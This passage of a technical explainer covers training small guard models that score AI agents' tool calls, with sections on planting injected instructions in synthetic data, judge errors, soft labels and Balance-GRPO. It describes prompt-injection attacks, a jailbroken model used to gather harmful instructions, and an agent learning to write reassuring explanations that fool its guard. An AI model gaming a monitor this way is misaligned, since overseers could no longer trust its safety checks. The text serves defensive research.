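5. **Label and filter.** Every action receives a label and a structured reason. A set of rules then checks the format, the origin of each argument and the position of the planted text. Finally, a language model grades the group from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including whether the planned call is really the unsafe one. A group stays if it scores at least 14 of 18 points and has no zero.

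For the office agent, a group would start with the first six calls. One version then sends the workbook to the old thread, another refuses to send it, and a third sends only the summary to the finance team. All three have the same prefix, including any mention of salaries or a contractor, so the guard has to examine the action to tell them apart. An unrelated run might send a salary file to the personnel department, which is entitled to it.

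The filter removes most of what StepGen generates. In a batch of 5,250 groups about injected instructions, 5,048 passed the rules, and 1,630 (31% of the batch) also passed the language model's grading. Planning a danger evidently doesn't guarantee a correct or believable example. The labels also depend partly on a model's judgment, because GLM-5.1 both annotates the individual steps and does the grading.

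Zheng and colleagues trained a guard with and without the harmless runs, again using equal numbers of examples. Including the harmless runs raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on TS-Bench-Harm, the tool calls that come from AgentHarm. This comparison covers the first stage of training, before Balance-GRPO, a later stage that evens out the two kinds of error. Benign use of a sensitive tool still accounted for 134 of the final guard's 307 false alarms.

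The range of risks in the examples also matters. About 63% of the retained pool concerns instructions hidden in tool results, and only 2% concerns malicious users. When the developers added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to the later stage of training, F1 rose by another 7.8 points on TS-Bench-Harm and fell by only 0.2 points on the AgentDojo calls. Still, a guard learns something about risks that are missing from its training data. StepGuard reached 74.9% accuracy on six of the eight sources of risk after training only on the other two, compared with 76.8% after training on all eight.

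### Choosing which examples to keep

The data engine behind *AgentDoG 1.5* also begins with a plan. It samples a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, sets whether the agent will handle the danger or fall for it, and outlines the run, including where the danger enters. A second stage expands the outline into a full conversation with tool calls. A rule checker and a model checker then discard malformed runs and runs whose behaviour doesn't match the planned label. The developers also remove some examples of the most common risks so that they don't crowd out rare ones.

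The project then cuts this pool to about 1,000 examples with *influence scores*, which estimate how far training on one example would move the guard in the right direction. The developers first write a small set of test prompts, each with a response that identifies the risk and a response that misses it. For each response they compute the gradient of the training loss, which shows how every parameter of the model affects the probability of that response. The score is:

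score = (gradient of the example) · (average over the prompts of w × [gradient of the right response − gradient of the wrong response])

The dot multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the products. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the model's current preference for the right response, so prompts the model has nearly mastered count for more. A high score means a training step on the example would make the right response more likely relative to the wrong one. The developers drop examples with low scores, which are redundant, irrelevant or in conflict with that aim.

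The method should also remove some wrong labels, since an example that teaches the guard to overlook a risk makes its verdicts worse. But the test prompts determine which examples count as useful, so if none involves an outside contractor, examples about contractors may score low and be dropped. The AgentDoG scores concern verdicts on whole runs, so a developer who wants a guard for single actions would have to write test prompts about single actions.

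*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuraGen, which produced the training data for Safiron, a guard that reads an agent's complete plan before any of it runs. AuraGen adds risks differently, by writing a harmless plan and then corrupting it. It may change one action, replace several consecutive actions, abandon the task for a harmful ending, or insert harmful actions in the middle and keep the original last step. The label still covers the whole plan, but when AuraGen changes a single action, its position is recorded, so a developer could derive labels for single actions from such plans.

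A scoring model rates each corrupted plan on five qualities, such as whether the later steps still make sense. Huang and colleagues found that filtering by simple cutoffs on these ratings helped little, and the strictest cutoff lowered Safiron's accuracy in naming the type of risk from 55.6% to 54.1%. Filtering with a small classifier, trained on human decisions to keep or discard examples, raised that accuracy to 60.2%. The share of harmful plans that Safiron detected hardly changed under any filter. Changing the ratio of harmless to harmful plans from 3:1 to 1:4 raised detection by 15 to 20 percentage points, while going from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only 2 to 5. Each example cost less than two cents to generate with GPT-5, about as much as one explained verdict from Astra.

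### What the labeller knows and the guard does not

A labeller can read a finished run to the end, unlike a guard that checks each action before it executes. Suppose the office agent sends the salary sheet to a mailing list called "budget review", and only the delivery receipt shows that a contractor is on the list. The judge can label the action correctly if it sees the receipt, but would otherwise have to guess.

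The extra information also creates examples that the guard cannot learn to tell apart. If the agent makes 100 such sends and ten of the lists include an outsider, the guard receives 100 similar inputs, 90 labeled safe and ten labeled unsafe. At best, it learns that such a send is unsafe 10% of the time. That is a sensible estimate for a training penalty, because the agent didn't know who was on the list either and could have checked. But a guard that must answer safe or unsafe will pass all 100. Training on written reasons does more damage, because if the reason for an unsafe label cites the receipt, the guard learns to cite receipts it wasn't shown.

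Gu and colleagues mark three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible from the run so far, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. They label only the actions from the first point to the last as needing intervention, so the guard does not learn to raise an alarm before there is any evidence. For part of the training, the guard model also acts as its own teacher. The teacher version gets the annotations, which the student version does not, and is told to explain the verdict from evidence that is already visible.

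*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of the later steps to warn earlier. Its guard learns two targets, one that marks only the hazardous action and another that also rises over the steps leading up to it. The second target suits a warning system but would make a poor training penalty, because it depends on how close a step is to the harm and not on whether the step contributed to it. The office agent, for example, would be penalized for checking the totals just before the leak.

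Another approach is to teach the guard to predict the outcome. In JANUS, GPT-5.5 summarizes what happened after each prefix, and the guard learns to write such a summary before giving a verdict. Xiong and colleagues compared three versions on LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks. Attacks succeeded in 21.1% of cases with a guard trained without forecasts, 7.5% with forecasts, and 5.3% when the guard received a summary of what actually happened next. Forecasts gave 86% of the improvement that the true summaries gave on this test, and 69% and 75% on two other tests.

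If a guard scores actions only after the rollout, it can read the results itself, which removes the mismatch. But it would be unsuitable for blocking actions, and it would penalize the agent for consequences the agent could not foresee.

### Mistakes that the guard inherits

Before paying for thousands of labels, a developer should compare the judge with people on a few hundred actions. *LPS-Bench* (2026) describes a sound procedure, although for whole trajectories rather than single actions. Two annotators independently rated 216 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 210, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched them on 202 of those, or 96.2%. Leaving out the six disputed runs raises this figure, since they are probably the hard ones. Counting all six as disagreements lowers it to 93.5%.

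The test actions should come from the agent that the guard will score, because the same judge can do well on one kind of action and badly on another. GPT-5.4 labelled about 8% of the safe AgentDojo actions unsafe, judging by the accuracy and F1 that Zheng and colleagues report. On TS-Bench-Harm, it labelled 130 of 206 safe actions (63%) unsafe and missed none of the unsafe ones. A guard trained on those labels would learn to label most safe actions unsafe.

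Whether the guard learns a judge's mistake depends on how consistently the judge makes it. Suppose two judges each label 10,000 safe office actions, and 1,000 of these are emails to the company's outside auditor, which the rules allow. The first judge mislabels one action in ten at random. The second labels every email to the auditor unsafe and makes no other mistakes. Each gets 1,000 labels wrong, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. The table shows the results when each judge labels every action three times.

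| | Random mistakes | Consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels after one verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels after a majority vote of three | 280 | 1,000 |
| Examples left if all three verdicts must agree | 7,300 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels among them | 10 | 1,000 |

At 2.1 cents per verdict, labeling 10,000 actions costs $210 with one verdict each and $630 with three. Keeping only the actions on which all three verdicts agree nearly eliminates random mistakes, but it discards 27% of the examples and raises the cost of each remaining one to 8.6 cents. A judge's verdicts differ mostly on borderline actions, so this filter removes the examples from which the guard could learn the most.

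Even with a single verdict per action, the first judge does less harm. It gives every kind of email nine safe labels for each unsafe one, so a guard that learns the general pattern calls them all safe. The second judge labels every email to the auditor unsafe, so its guard will raise a false alarm on each one, and the agent will learn to stop writing to the auditor.

Real mistakes seem to be more systematic than random. Zheng and colleagues ran several guards repeatedly on the same examples. The earlier AgentDoG guard was wrong on 73.5% of the safe ones, but its verdict flipped on only 6.3%. Asking such a model again mostly produces the same error. A second judge from another developer, or human review of actions sorted by type, is more likely to expose it. In the AgentAlign part of the TS-Bench training data, three models from different developers voted on each label, but human checkers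 agreed with only 90.4% of the results.

Random mistakes average out only partly, because a small guard can memorize individual wrong labels and because violations are rare. Suppose the judge labels the 450,000 actions that contain 1,000 violations. If it catches 90% of the violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe actions, it produces 900 correct unsafe labels and 4,490 wrong ones. To remove most of the wrong ones, a second judge needs to check only the 5,390 actions labeled unsafe, which costs about $113. If the second judge has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, 810 correct unsafe labels and 45 wrong ones remain.

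## Choosing and training the small guard

Once the actions have labels, a developer has to choose the type of model, how much of the agent's run it will read, and the training loss. These choices constrain each other. For example, some very small models cannot process a long prefix, and a guard that writes out its reasoning rarely gives a useful probability.

### What kind of model

An encoder is the smallest kind of guard that reads text on its own. It processes the whole input in one pass without generating text, and a classification layer turns the result into a probability for each label. *HarmAug-Guard*, an early example from 2024, has 435 million parameters and learned from a safety model with more than 7 billion. Its developers jailbroke a language model (tricked it into ignoring its safety training) to get harmful instructions for the training set. In Mozilla's tests, the classifier's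 F1 was 96 on the chat prompts of WildGuardMix, but 63 on attacks hidden in emails and 17 on attacks hidden in tables. The office agent reads emails and workbooks, so it would need a classifier trained on such attacks.

Later projects kept the small encoder and changed the training. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained an encoder with 395 million parameters on about 127,000 labelled conversations. Its mean F1 on public chat-moderation tests was 82.9, compared with 82.1 for GuardReasoner-1B, a guard three times the size that reasons before it answers. The encoder also stayed accurate when Na corrupted a large share of the training labels at random. This is reassuring for anyone who trains on a judge's verdicts, but the result may not hold for consistent mistakes. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes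 classifiers that run without a graphics processor. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, which had the best F1 of several candidates on a benchmark with trusted labels, although that F1, averaged over categories of harm, was only 52.

The next step up is a small language model that writes its verdict as text. It may write only a label, reason before giving a label, or give the label and explain it on request. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these forms on nine chat-moderation tests. The table gives F1 averaged over three tasks (spotting harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses) and times for inputs processed eight at a time.

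| Guard | What it writes | Mean F1 | Milliseconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | A label | 84.5 | 54 |
| ThinkGuard, 8B | A label, then an optional explanation | 78.6 | 38 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | Reasoning, then a label | 84.0 | 792 |
| RealGuard, 8B | A label, after reasoning without text | 84.9 | 57 |

RealGuard replaces the written reasoning with *latent reasoning*. The model feeds its internal state back in as the next input, then writes the label. The 8B version averages fewer than two of these feedback steps per verdict. During training, the internal states replace the written reasons one task at a time. For audits, a separate small model can turn the states into an explanation, which takes another 245 milliseconds.

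Written reasoning adds little accuracy in chat moderation. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter base model twice on the same data, and it scored an F1 of 81.35 when trained with written reasons and 81.42 when trained with labels alone. When the model generated its reasoning again, its verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was mostly determined before the model wrote anything. Na adds that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

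Judging an agent's action can be harder than judging a chat message, and results on chat are a poor guide to results on actions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3, which writes only a label, had an F1 of 82 on the AgentHarm calls and 26 on the AgentDojo calls. StepGuard, which writes about 196 tokens and takes 0.6 seconds, scored 75 and 93. But StepGuard also trained on agent runs and Llama Guard did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A developer can find out whether reasoning helps by repeating Na's experiment on labelled actions. Until then, a label-only language model is the sensible default, because it answers in about 50 milliseconds and can read a long prefix.

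A *probe* takes less compute than any of these. It is a small classifier on the internal activations of a model that is already running, so no second model has to process the text (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). In a preliminary comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 5,377 parameters detected harmful prompts with an F1 of 86.9, beating GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) shrank the classifier to a logic circuit with 3.5 gates on average. These circuits had a mean accuracy of 80.5% over 24 tasks on the open model Gemma-2-9B, and a server running a thousand of them at once kept 97–98% of its normal speed.

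A probe that reads the activations of an agent in training slowly goes out of date, because every update to the agent changes the probe's input. A probe on a frozen model avoids this, but the frozen model has to read every prefix, which removes most of the saving in compute.

### What the guard reads

Na's encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, enough for one action and its result in the example run (439 tokens). StepGuard's training allowed 16,384 tokens, enough for 37 action-result pairs of that size.

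The simplest way to shorten the input is to keep only the last few actions. With a window of three, the office agent's guard would see the agent create a document, write the summary and check the totals, and then propose to send a workbook to a thread. The contractor's address appeared in the second call and the salary sheet in the third, so the guard would see neither. A window is safe only for rules that the guard can check from the proposed action alone, such as a ban on deleting files.

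A running summary keeps more, but it has to drop details before later actions show which ones matter. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACE* with MAGE, a guard that revises a 512-token memory at every step. As the input grew to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's safety rate on the LongSafety test fell from 78% to 55%, while that of their own system, TRACE, fell from 79% to 76%. The inputs were long texts with the most relevant paragraphs sorted to the front, which are quite different from an agent's tool calls.

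TRACE compresses the run in one go, after reading all of it:

1. A language model called the compressor reads the trajectory followed by 16 trainable *query tokens*. Its internal states at those 16 positions become a compact record of the evidence.
2. TRACE appends the record to the original trajectory, and a second, frozen model called the reader processes both.
3. A classification layer turns the reader's last internal state into a probability that the run is unsafe.

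With Qwen3-8B as the base model, TRACE classified 91.6% of the runs in ASSEBench correctly, compared with 80.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. On two other tests it led by 1 to 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy on ASSEBench dropped to 70.8% when the researchers replaced the trained query tokens with random ones, so the record carries information about risk. TRACE also trains only 8.5 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for fine-tuning the whole model.

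But TRACE doesn't shorten the input, because the reader still processes the full trajectory. It took 183 milliseconds per verdict and used 31.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 155 milliseconds and 15.4 gigabytes for the fine-tuned model. TRACE was also trained on one label per trajectory, so scoring single actions would require training it on prefixes, each labeled for its newest action. For runs of a few dozen actions, the full prefix is the better choice, especially since caching removes most of the computation needed to reread it.

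The format of an action can also affect a guard's false alarm rate. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote each tool call in TS-Bench as an equivalent shell command. The false alarm rate on the AgentDojo calls rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the five agent guards and did not change for the fifth, StepGuard. The increase disappeared when a program converted every command back to the standard format before the guard read it.

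Most of the guards that read the agent's explanation of its action changed their verdicts when the researchers deleted it. Giving the guard this explanation is risky during the agent's training, because an agent penalized for unsafe verdicts could learn to write reassuring explanations instead of acting safely. Leaving the explanation out of both the guard's training data and its input prevents this.

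### Hard labels and soft labels

The standard loss for a guard is *cross-entropy*. If the guard gives probability p to "unsafe", and the label y is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, the loss is:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

A *hard label* is 0 or 1. Distillation can instead use the judge's probability q as a *soft label*, which replaces y in the same formula.

Suppose the office agent emails the budget summary to a firm that its company has just bought. The rules don't say whether that firm counts as an outside address, and the judge is 70% sure that the action is unsafe. The hard label for this action is 1, and the soft label is 0.7. The table shows the loss for four possible values of the guard's output p, and the push that each label gives to the guard's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability). The push is the label minus p.

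| Guard's probability p | Loss, hard label 1 | Push | Loss, soft label 0.7 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.40 | 0.63 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.10 | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 1.39 | −0.29 |

Training on the hard label keeps pushing the guard towards certainty. The loss on the soft label is lowest when the guard predicts 0.7, so training pulls a more confident guard back down.

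Hard labels can preserve the same uncertainty only across many similar examples, and only if the judge samples each label from its own probabilities. If the judge always returns its more likely answer, as developers often set it to do, every such email gets the label "unsafe" and the guard learns a probability near 1. Soft labels therefore help most when borderline actions are rare and the judge is deterministic.

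Soft labels are less informative when the judge is nearly always certain. The 2015 distillation method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean handles this by dividing the raw scores of both models by a number, the *temperature*, before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 4, a judge's probability of 0.999 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.76, so the student can learn that one case was clearer than the other. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1. If some actions also have a label from a person or a program, the developer can train on a weighted sum of the loss on those labels and the loss on the soft labels.

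### Getting a probability from a judge that writes text

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. If the prompt asks for the label alone, the developer can read off these numbers. Suppose the judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.63, "safe" 0.27 and all other words 0.10. Then:

q = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70

This costs nothing extra, but the provider has to make the probabilities available, and the judge has to answer before it explains. If the judge first writes a paragraph arguing that the email is unsafe, it is almost certain to answer "unsafe", however doubtful it was at the start. Na found this pattern in a reasoning guard, whose confidence clustered near 0 and 1. As a result, the guard caught far fewer harmful inputs than the label-only encoder when both had to keep false alarms very low.

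A developer who wants the judge to reason before giving a verdict can ask it the same question several times and use the fraction of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. Seven out of ten gives a score of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.14. Ten explained verdicts on each of 20,000 actions would cost up to $4,200 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $420 for one each, so it makes sense to repeat only the doubtful cases.

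Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *DT-Guard* for 1.9 million chat examples from public datasets. The judge, GLM-5.1, labelled each example once. Examples stayed if this label matched the dataset's, and the judge labelled the rest three more times. Human experts reviewed the examples whose three new labels agreed, and those with a split vote got the label "Borderline". A developer could turn split votes into soft labels of 1/3 and 2/3. These show where the judge's labels vary, but not where they are consistently wrong.

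*ProbGuard* (2026) samples many continuations of a partly written chat answer to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. The same procedure on an agent's prefix would estimate how likely the run is to end in a violation, but it would require many extra attempts per prefix.

The judge can also write a number such as "70%" if the prompt asks for one. These numbers are generated text like any other, so the developer should compare a few hundred of them with human labels before training on them.

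### Reasoning in training, labels in use

A guard can learn from written reasons and still answer with a label alone. DT-Guard is a 4-billion-parameter chat guard that works in this way. GLM-5.1 wrote a reasoning text for each training example, followed by the user's intent (normal, risky or attack), the category of risk and the safety label. The training then had three rounds:

1. **Mixed training.** The model learned all the Borderline examples with their reasoning. Of the remaining examples, half had the reasoning and half had only the labels.
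2. **Correction.** The model answered every training example three times. Where all three answers were wrong, it trained again on the example with its reasoning.
3. **Preference training.** Where only some of the answers were wrong, the developers paired a right answer with a wrong one. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer of each pair more likely relative to the other.

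The model needed no more training on examples it got right three times. In use, DT-Guard writes only the intent, the category and the label. The table shows the mean F1 on 17 chat tests for different versions, all run without written reasoning.

| Training | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.1 |
| Labels and intent | 85.6 |
| Reasoning on every example | 82.8 |
| Reasoning on half of the examples | 84.0 |
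| Reasoning on Borderline examples and half of the rest | 86.0 |
| The same, after correction | 86.4 |
| The same, after preference training | 87.8 |

Including reasoning in every training example made the guard worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the guard learning to rely on reasoning text that it doesn't write in use. Including reasoning only in selected examples gained just 0.4 points over training on labels and intent. The correction and preference rounds added another 1.8 points. Both rounds used reasoning texts, but no version went through them with labels alone, so the results support targeted training on hard cases more firmly than they support reasoning.

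The final version of DT-Guard beat Qwen3Guard-8B, which has twice as many parameters and scored 85.8 on the same tests. The paper gives no timings, but DT-Guard is probably about as fast as Qwen3Guard-4B, which is the same size, also writes a short structured answer, and took 54 milliseconds in the *RealGuard* comparison.

Written reasons may be more useful when examples are scarce. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) found that guards trained to reason needed far fewer examples than label-only guards to reach competitive accuracy. They also trained guards whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. A developer could keep the reasoning off when scoring every action of a training run, then turn it on for the few actions that a person wants to check.

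### Reinforcement learning for the guard

The guard itself can also learn through reinforcement learning. With GRPO, it generates several answers to the same example, and each answer's reward depends on how well it matches the known labels.

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard in this way on about 2,200 labelled tool calls, with 16 answers to each. After some brief reasoning, the guard answers three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the action is safe, controversial or unsafe. The reward starts at 1 and loses a third for each wrong answer:

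reward = 1 − ⅓ · [request wrong] − ⅓ · [attack link wrong] − ⅓ · [safety rating wrong]

Each bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. For the office agent's seventh call, the correct answers are a harmless request, no attack and an unsafe action. A guard that gets the first two right but rates the action safe scores ⅔, while one that gets only the safety rating right scores ⅓. So the reward can favour an answer with the wrong safety rating. StepGuard's reward prevents this by giving half a point for the right verdict and, only if the verdict is right, another half for naming the right source of risk. Even so, TS-Guard had a higher F1 and fewer false alarms with the three-part reward than with a reward for the safety rating alone.

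Mou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning alone generalized better than supervised training, whether or not reinforcement learning followed it. They suggest that supervised training made the model's answers too uniform to allow much exploration. But Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard in two stages, and the second raised its accuracy, so the best order may depend on the base model and the data.

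Reinforcement learning of this kind discards the uncertainty that soft labels preserve. If similar emails are unsafe 70% of the time, the answer "unsafe" earns the reward in 70% of cases and "safe" in 30%, so the guard scores best by always answering "unsafe". Cross-entropy training would instead bring its probability of "unsafe" to 0.7. A developer who plans to use the guard's probability as well as its verdict should therefore train with cross-entropy or recalibrate the guard afterwards.

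After supervised training, StepGuard was over-defensive, with an accuracy of 91.1% on unsafe examples and 69.3% on safe ones. *Balance-GRPO*, the second stage of its training, corrects such a gap by changing how strongly each example counts. If A is the ordinary GRPO advantage of an answer, the adjusted advantage is:

A′ = c · ω · A

The factor c offsets unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch. It equals the batch size divided by twice the number of examples with the same label, within fixed limits. The factor ω depends on the accuracy gap Δ, the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, measured on the current batch relative to a target:

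ω = 1 + λ · max(−Δ, 0) for safe examples

ω = 1 + λ · max(Δ, 0) for unsafe examples

Zheng and colleagues set λ to 2, ignored gaps below 0.02 and kept the weights between 0.75 and 1.5. With StepGuard's accuracies after supervised training and a target gap of zero, Δ is −0.218, so safe examples get a weight of about 1.4 and unsafe examples keep a weight of 1. The weights return to 1 as the gap closes, which removes the need to choose a fixed correction in advance.

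The table shows the accuracy of five versions of the guard on recorded examples. "Extra safe examples" means that 70% of the training examples were safe, and "fixed weights" means that safe examples had a weight of 1.5 and unsafe examples a weight of 0.5 throughout training.

| Training | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 21.8 | 79.7% |
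| Extra safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 8.3 | 81.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 13.0 | 81.5% |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 | 81.8% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 8.0 | 82.2% |

Balance-GRPO shifted the guard's errors from false alarms to misses more than it reduced them. Compared with supervised training alone, the false alarm rate fell from 30.7% to 21.6%, while the miss rate rose from 8.9% to 13.6%. The simpler corrections narrowed the gap between the two rates just as much but overshot, leaving the guard with a higher miss rate than false alarm rate.

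On AgentDojo, an agent completed 90.7% of its harmless tasks behind the Balance-GRPO guard, compared with 85.3% behind the guard trained with ordinary GRPO, though attacks succeeded slightly more often (1.2% of the time, up from 0.9%). On 100 agent runs that people had checked by hand, the Balance-GRPO guard was 8 points more accurate on safe examples and 6 points more accurate on unsafe ones. Both stages of training together took about eight hours on one Nvidia H200, or about $24 at $3 an hour, far less than the labels cost.

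A guard that scores an agent in training may need to be more accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones. At a false alarm rate of 21.6%, the eight safe actions in the office agent's run would produce 1.7 false alarms per attempt, even if the agent never leaked anything. Developers can set the difference in accuracy they want with the target gap. With a target of 0.1, Balance-GRPO gives extra weight to safe examples until the guard is 10 percentage points more accurate on them than on unsafe ones.

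## Measuring what the small guard gets wrong

Three numbers may be reported as a finished guard's accuracy. Its *agreement* is the share of actions it labels the same way as the judge that taught it. Its *accuracy* is the share it labels correctly, with the correct label determined by people, an executable check or a planted danger. Both are usually measured on a test set, so a developer also needs the guard's accuracy on the agent's own actions, which the guard will score during training.

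A guard's accuracy can fall anywhere in a wide range even when it agrees with the judge on most actions. When the two give different labels to the same action, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the judge is right on 92% of actions and the guard agrees with it on 95%. The guard's accuracy is 87% if the judge is right in every disagreement, and 97% if the guard is.

Some published scores measure agreement with a model's labels more than accuracy. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained PolicyGuard-4B to decide whether a record of web actions breaks a written rule. Most of the labels came from gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that imitated a sample of human labels, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. PolicyGuard-4B matched the labels on 90.1% of the test pairs, each made up of a record and a rule. When people labelled 287 pairs afresh,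 they matched 89.8% of the existing labels. If that figure holds for the test set, the guard's accuracy against human labels could be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%.

A judge can also err mostly in one direction. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) generated tool calls under rules that a program can check, such as a limit on the size of a transfer, and had Claude Sonnet 5 label the same calls. Of the 1,095 calls that the program marked as violations, Sonnet labelled 180 (16%) compliant. Of the 1,941 that the program marked compliant, Sonnet labelled only 11 as violations. Shang and colleagues did not resolve all of these disagreements by hand, but if the program was right each time, a guard that always agreed with Sonnet would miss about one violation in six.

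### How a student can outscore its teacher

The table shows the accuracy of the *AgentDoG 1.5* guards on two tests of whole trajectories. A guard that labelled every run in ATBench safe would score 50.3%.

| Model | ATBench, before guard training | ATBench, after | R-Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 48.6% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 2B | 59.1% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 45.9% | 72.4% | 92.2% |
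| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B, also trained to name the risk | 45.9% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 8B | 45.3% | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4, the teacher | – | 73.7% | 93.3% |

With 1,000 runs in ATBench, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the standard 4B guard and GPT-5.4 are practically tied. The version that also names the risk beats its teacher, GPT-5.4, by 4.7 points. It was trained on labels from the scenario plans, so it learned the planned label even for runs GPT-5.4 would have misjudged.

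The student also has an advantage on ATBench because its training runs came from a program that builds on the one that produced the test and sorts risks into the same categories. It learns from those runs where the test's developers draw the line between safe and unsafe, which GPT-5.4 has to infer from the prompt. The gap between the student and GPT-5.4 is largest in naming the source of the risk in an unsafe run, where the standard 4B guard was right 75.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 33.6%. On R-Judge, which another team built, GPT-5.4 beat every guard.

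A guard that learns from a judge's verdicts has neither advantage, so the judge's own accuracy is the realistic target.

On ATBench, larger guards did better, up to 4 billion parameters. The 0.8B guard raised a false alarm on 48% of the safe runs and missed 31% of the unsafe ones. The pattern is less regular on R-Judge, where the 2B guard did worse than the 0.8B one. The 8B guard did worse than the 4B guard on both tests, perhaps because it started from Llama 3.1, which is older than the Qwen3.5 models used for the others. It caught 98.8% of the unsafe runs in R-Judge, but nearly a third of its alarms were false. A developer with the budget for two training runs may learn more from trying a second base model than from doubling the size of the first.

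### One model, two scores

Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with GPT-5.4 on single actions. Across two tests, StepGuard's average accuracy was 84.8% and GPT-5.4's was 81.3%. StepGuard scored 95.7% on the AgentDojo calls, where the danger is an instruction planted by an attacker. On the AgentHarm calls, where the user's request may itself be harmful, StepGuard scored 73.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.8%. The AgentHarm set has only 416 calls, so both AgentHarm scores have a margin of error of about four points.

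The weaker result also mattered when StepGuard checked an agent's actions live. On AgentHarm, the guard cut the agent's harm score from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed as much harmless work as before.

*AgentDoG 1.5* reports that GPT-5.4 scores 73.7% on ATBench, while Zheng and colleagues report 65.9%. This 7.8-point gap is larger than the student's lead over its teacher.

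The most likely cause is the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for four to eight sentences on the evidence, intent, consequences and decision, followed by a verdict. They also told it that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe. The first *AgentDoG* (2026) paper used a prompt that allows only "safe" or "unsafe" as an answer, and its successor used new prompts that ask for reasoning. Other settings may also have differed. Neither project's set-up was better in every case, since the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 85.6% on R-Judge in *AgentDoG 1.5* and 90.2% in the StepGuard paper.

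Shang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they gave one untrained 14-billion-parameter model the same tool calls under three prompts. The table shows how often the model flagged each kind of call.

| What the prompt asks for | Violations flagged | Compliant calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| The relevant rule and evidence, then a verdict in a second request | 84.5% | 3.4% |
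| Rule, evidence, verdict and reason in one answer | 96.7% | 6.6% |

Changing only the prompt cut the judge's miss rate from 24% to about 3%. Because a judge's score depends on both the model and the prompt, a developer should test the judge with the exact prompt that will label the guard's training data. Beating a badly prompted judge is weak evidence that a guard is accurate.

### Whole runs and single actions

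A guard's high score on whole runs is weak evidence that it judges single actions well. The earlier AgentDoG guard averaged 74.1% accuracy on whole runs but was right on only 52.5% of single actions. It scored 53.7% on the AgentDojo calls. A guard that passed every call would have scored about 71%, because roughly that share of the calls are safe.

Almost all of the guard's errors on single actions were false alarms, probably because it was trained to judge whole runs. That task requires detecting whether anything went wrong anywhere in the run, so the guard learns to react to danger in any part of the text. Once an attacker's instruction appears in the office agent's mailbox, it stays in the prefix of every later action, including those where the agent ignores it.

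Guards trained on single actions also do poorly on whole runs. TS-Guard, one such guard, was 84.0% accurate on single actions and 71.5% accurate on whole runs. On 100 runs checked by hand, it was 56% accurate. A developer who needs both kinds of verdict should test both and check what each benchmark covers, since many with "agent" in the title score only finished runs.

### Outside the training domain

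Wen and colleagues tested PolicyGuard-4B on unfamiliar types of website by leaving one of five types out of the training data at a time. Accuracy fell only from 93.3% on the familiar types to 90.8% on the new one, which suggests it transfers well, although the rules for all five types came from the same process.

Shang and colleagues then ran it on PolicyGym, their own test set. The table compares the two results. The error rates in the first column were calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

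| | Its own benchmark | PolicyGym |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| Miss rate | 18% | 34% |
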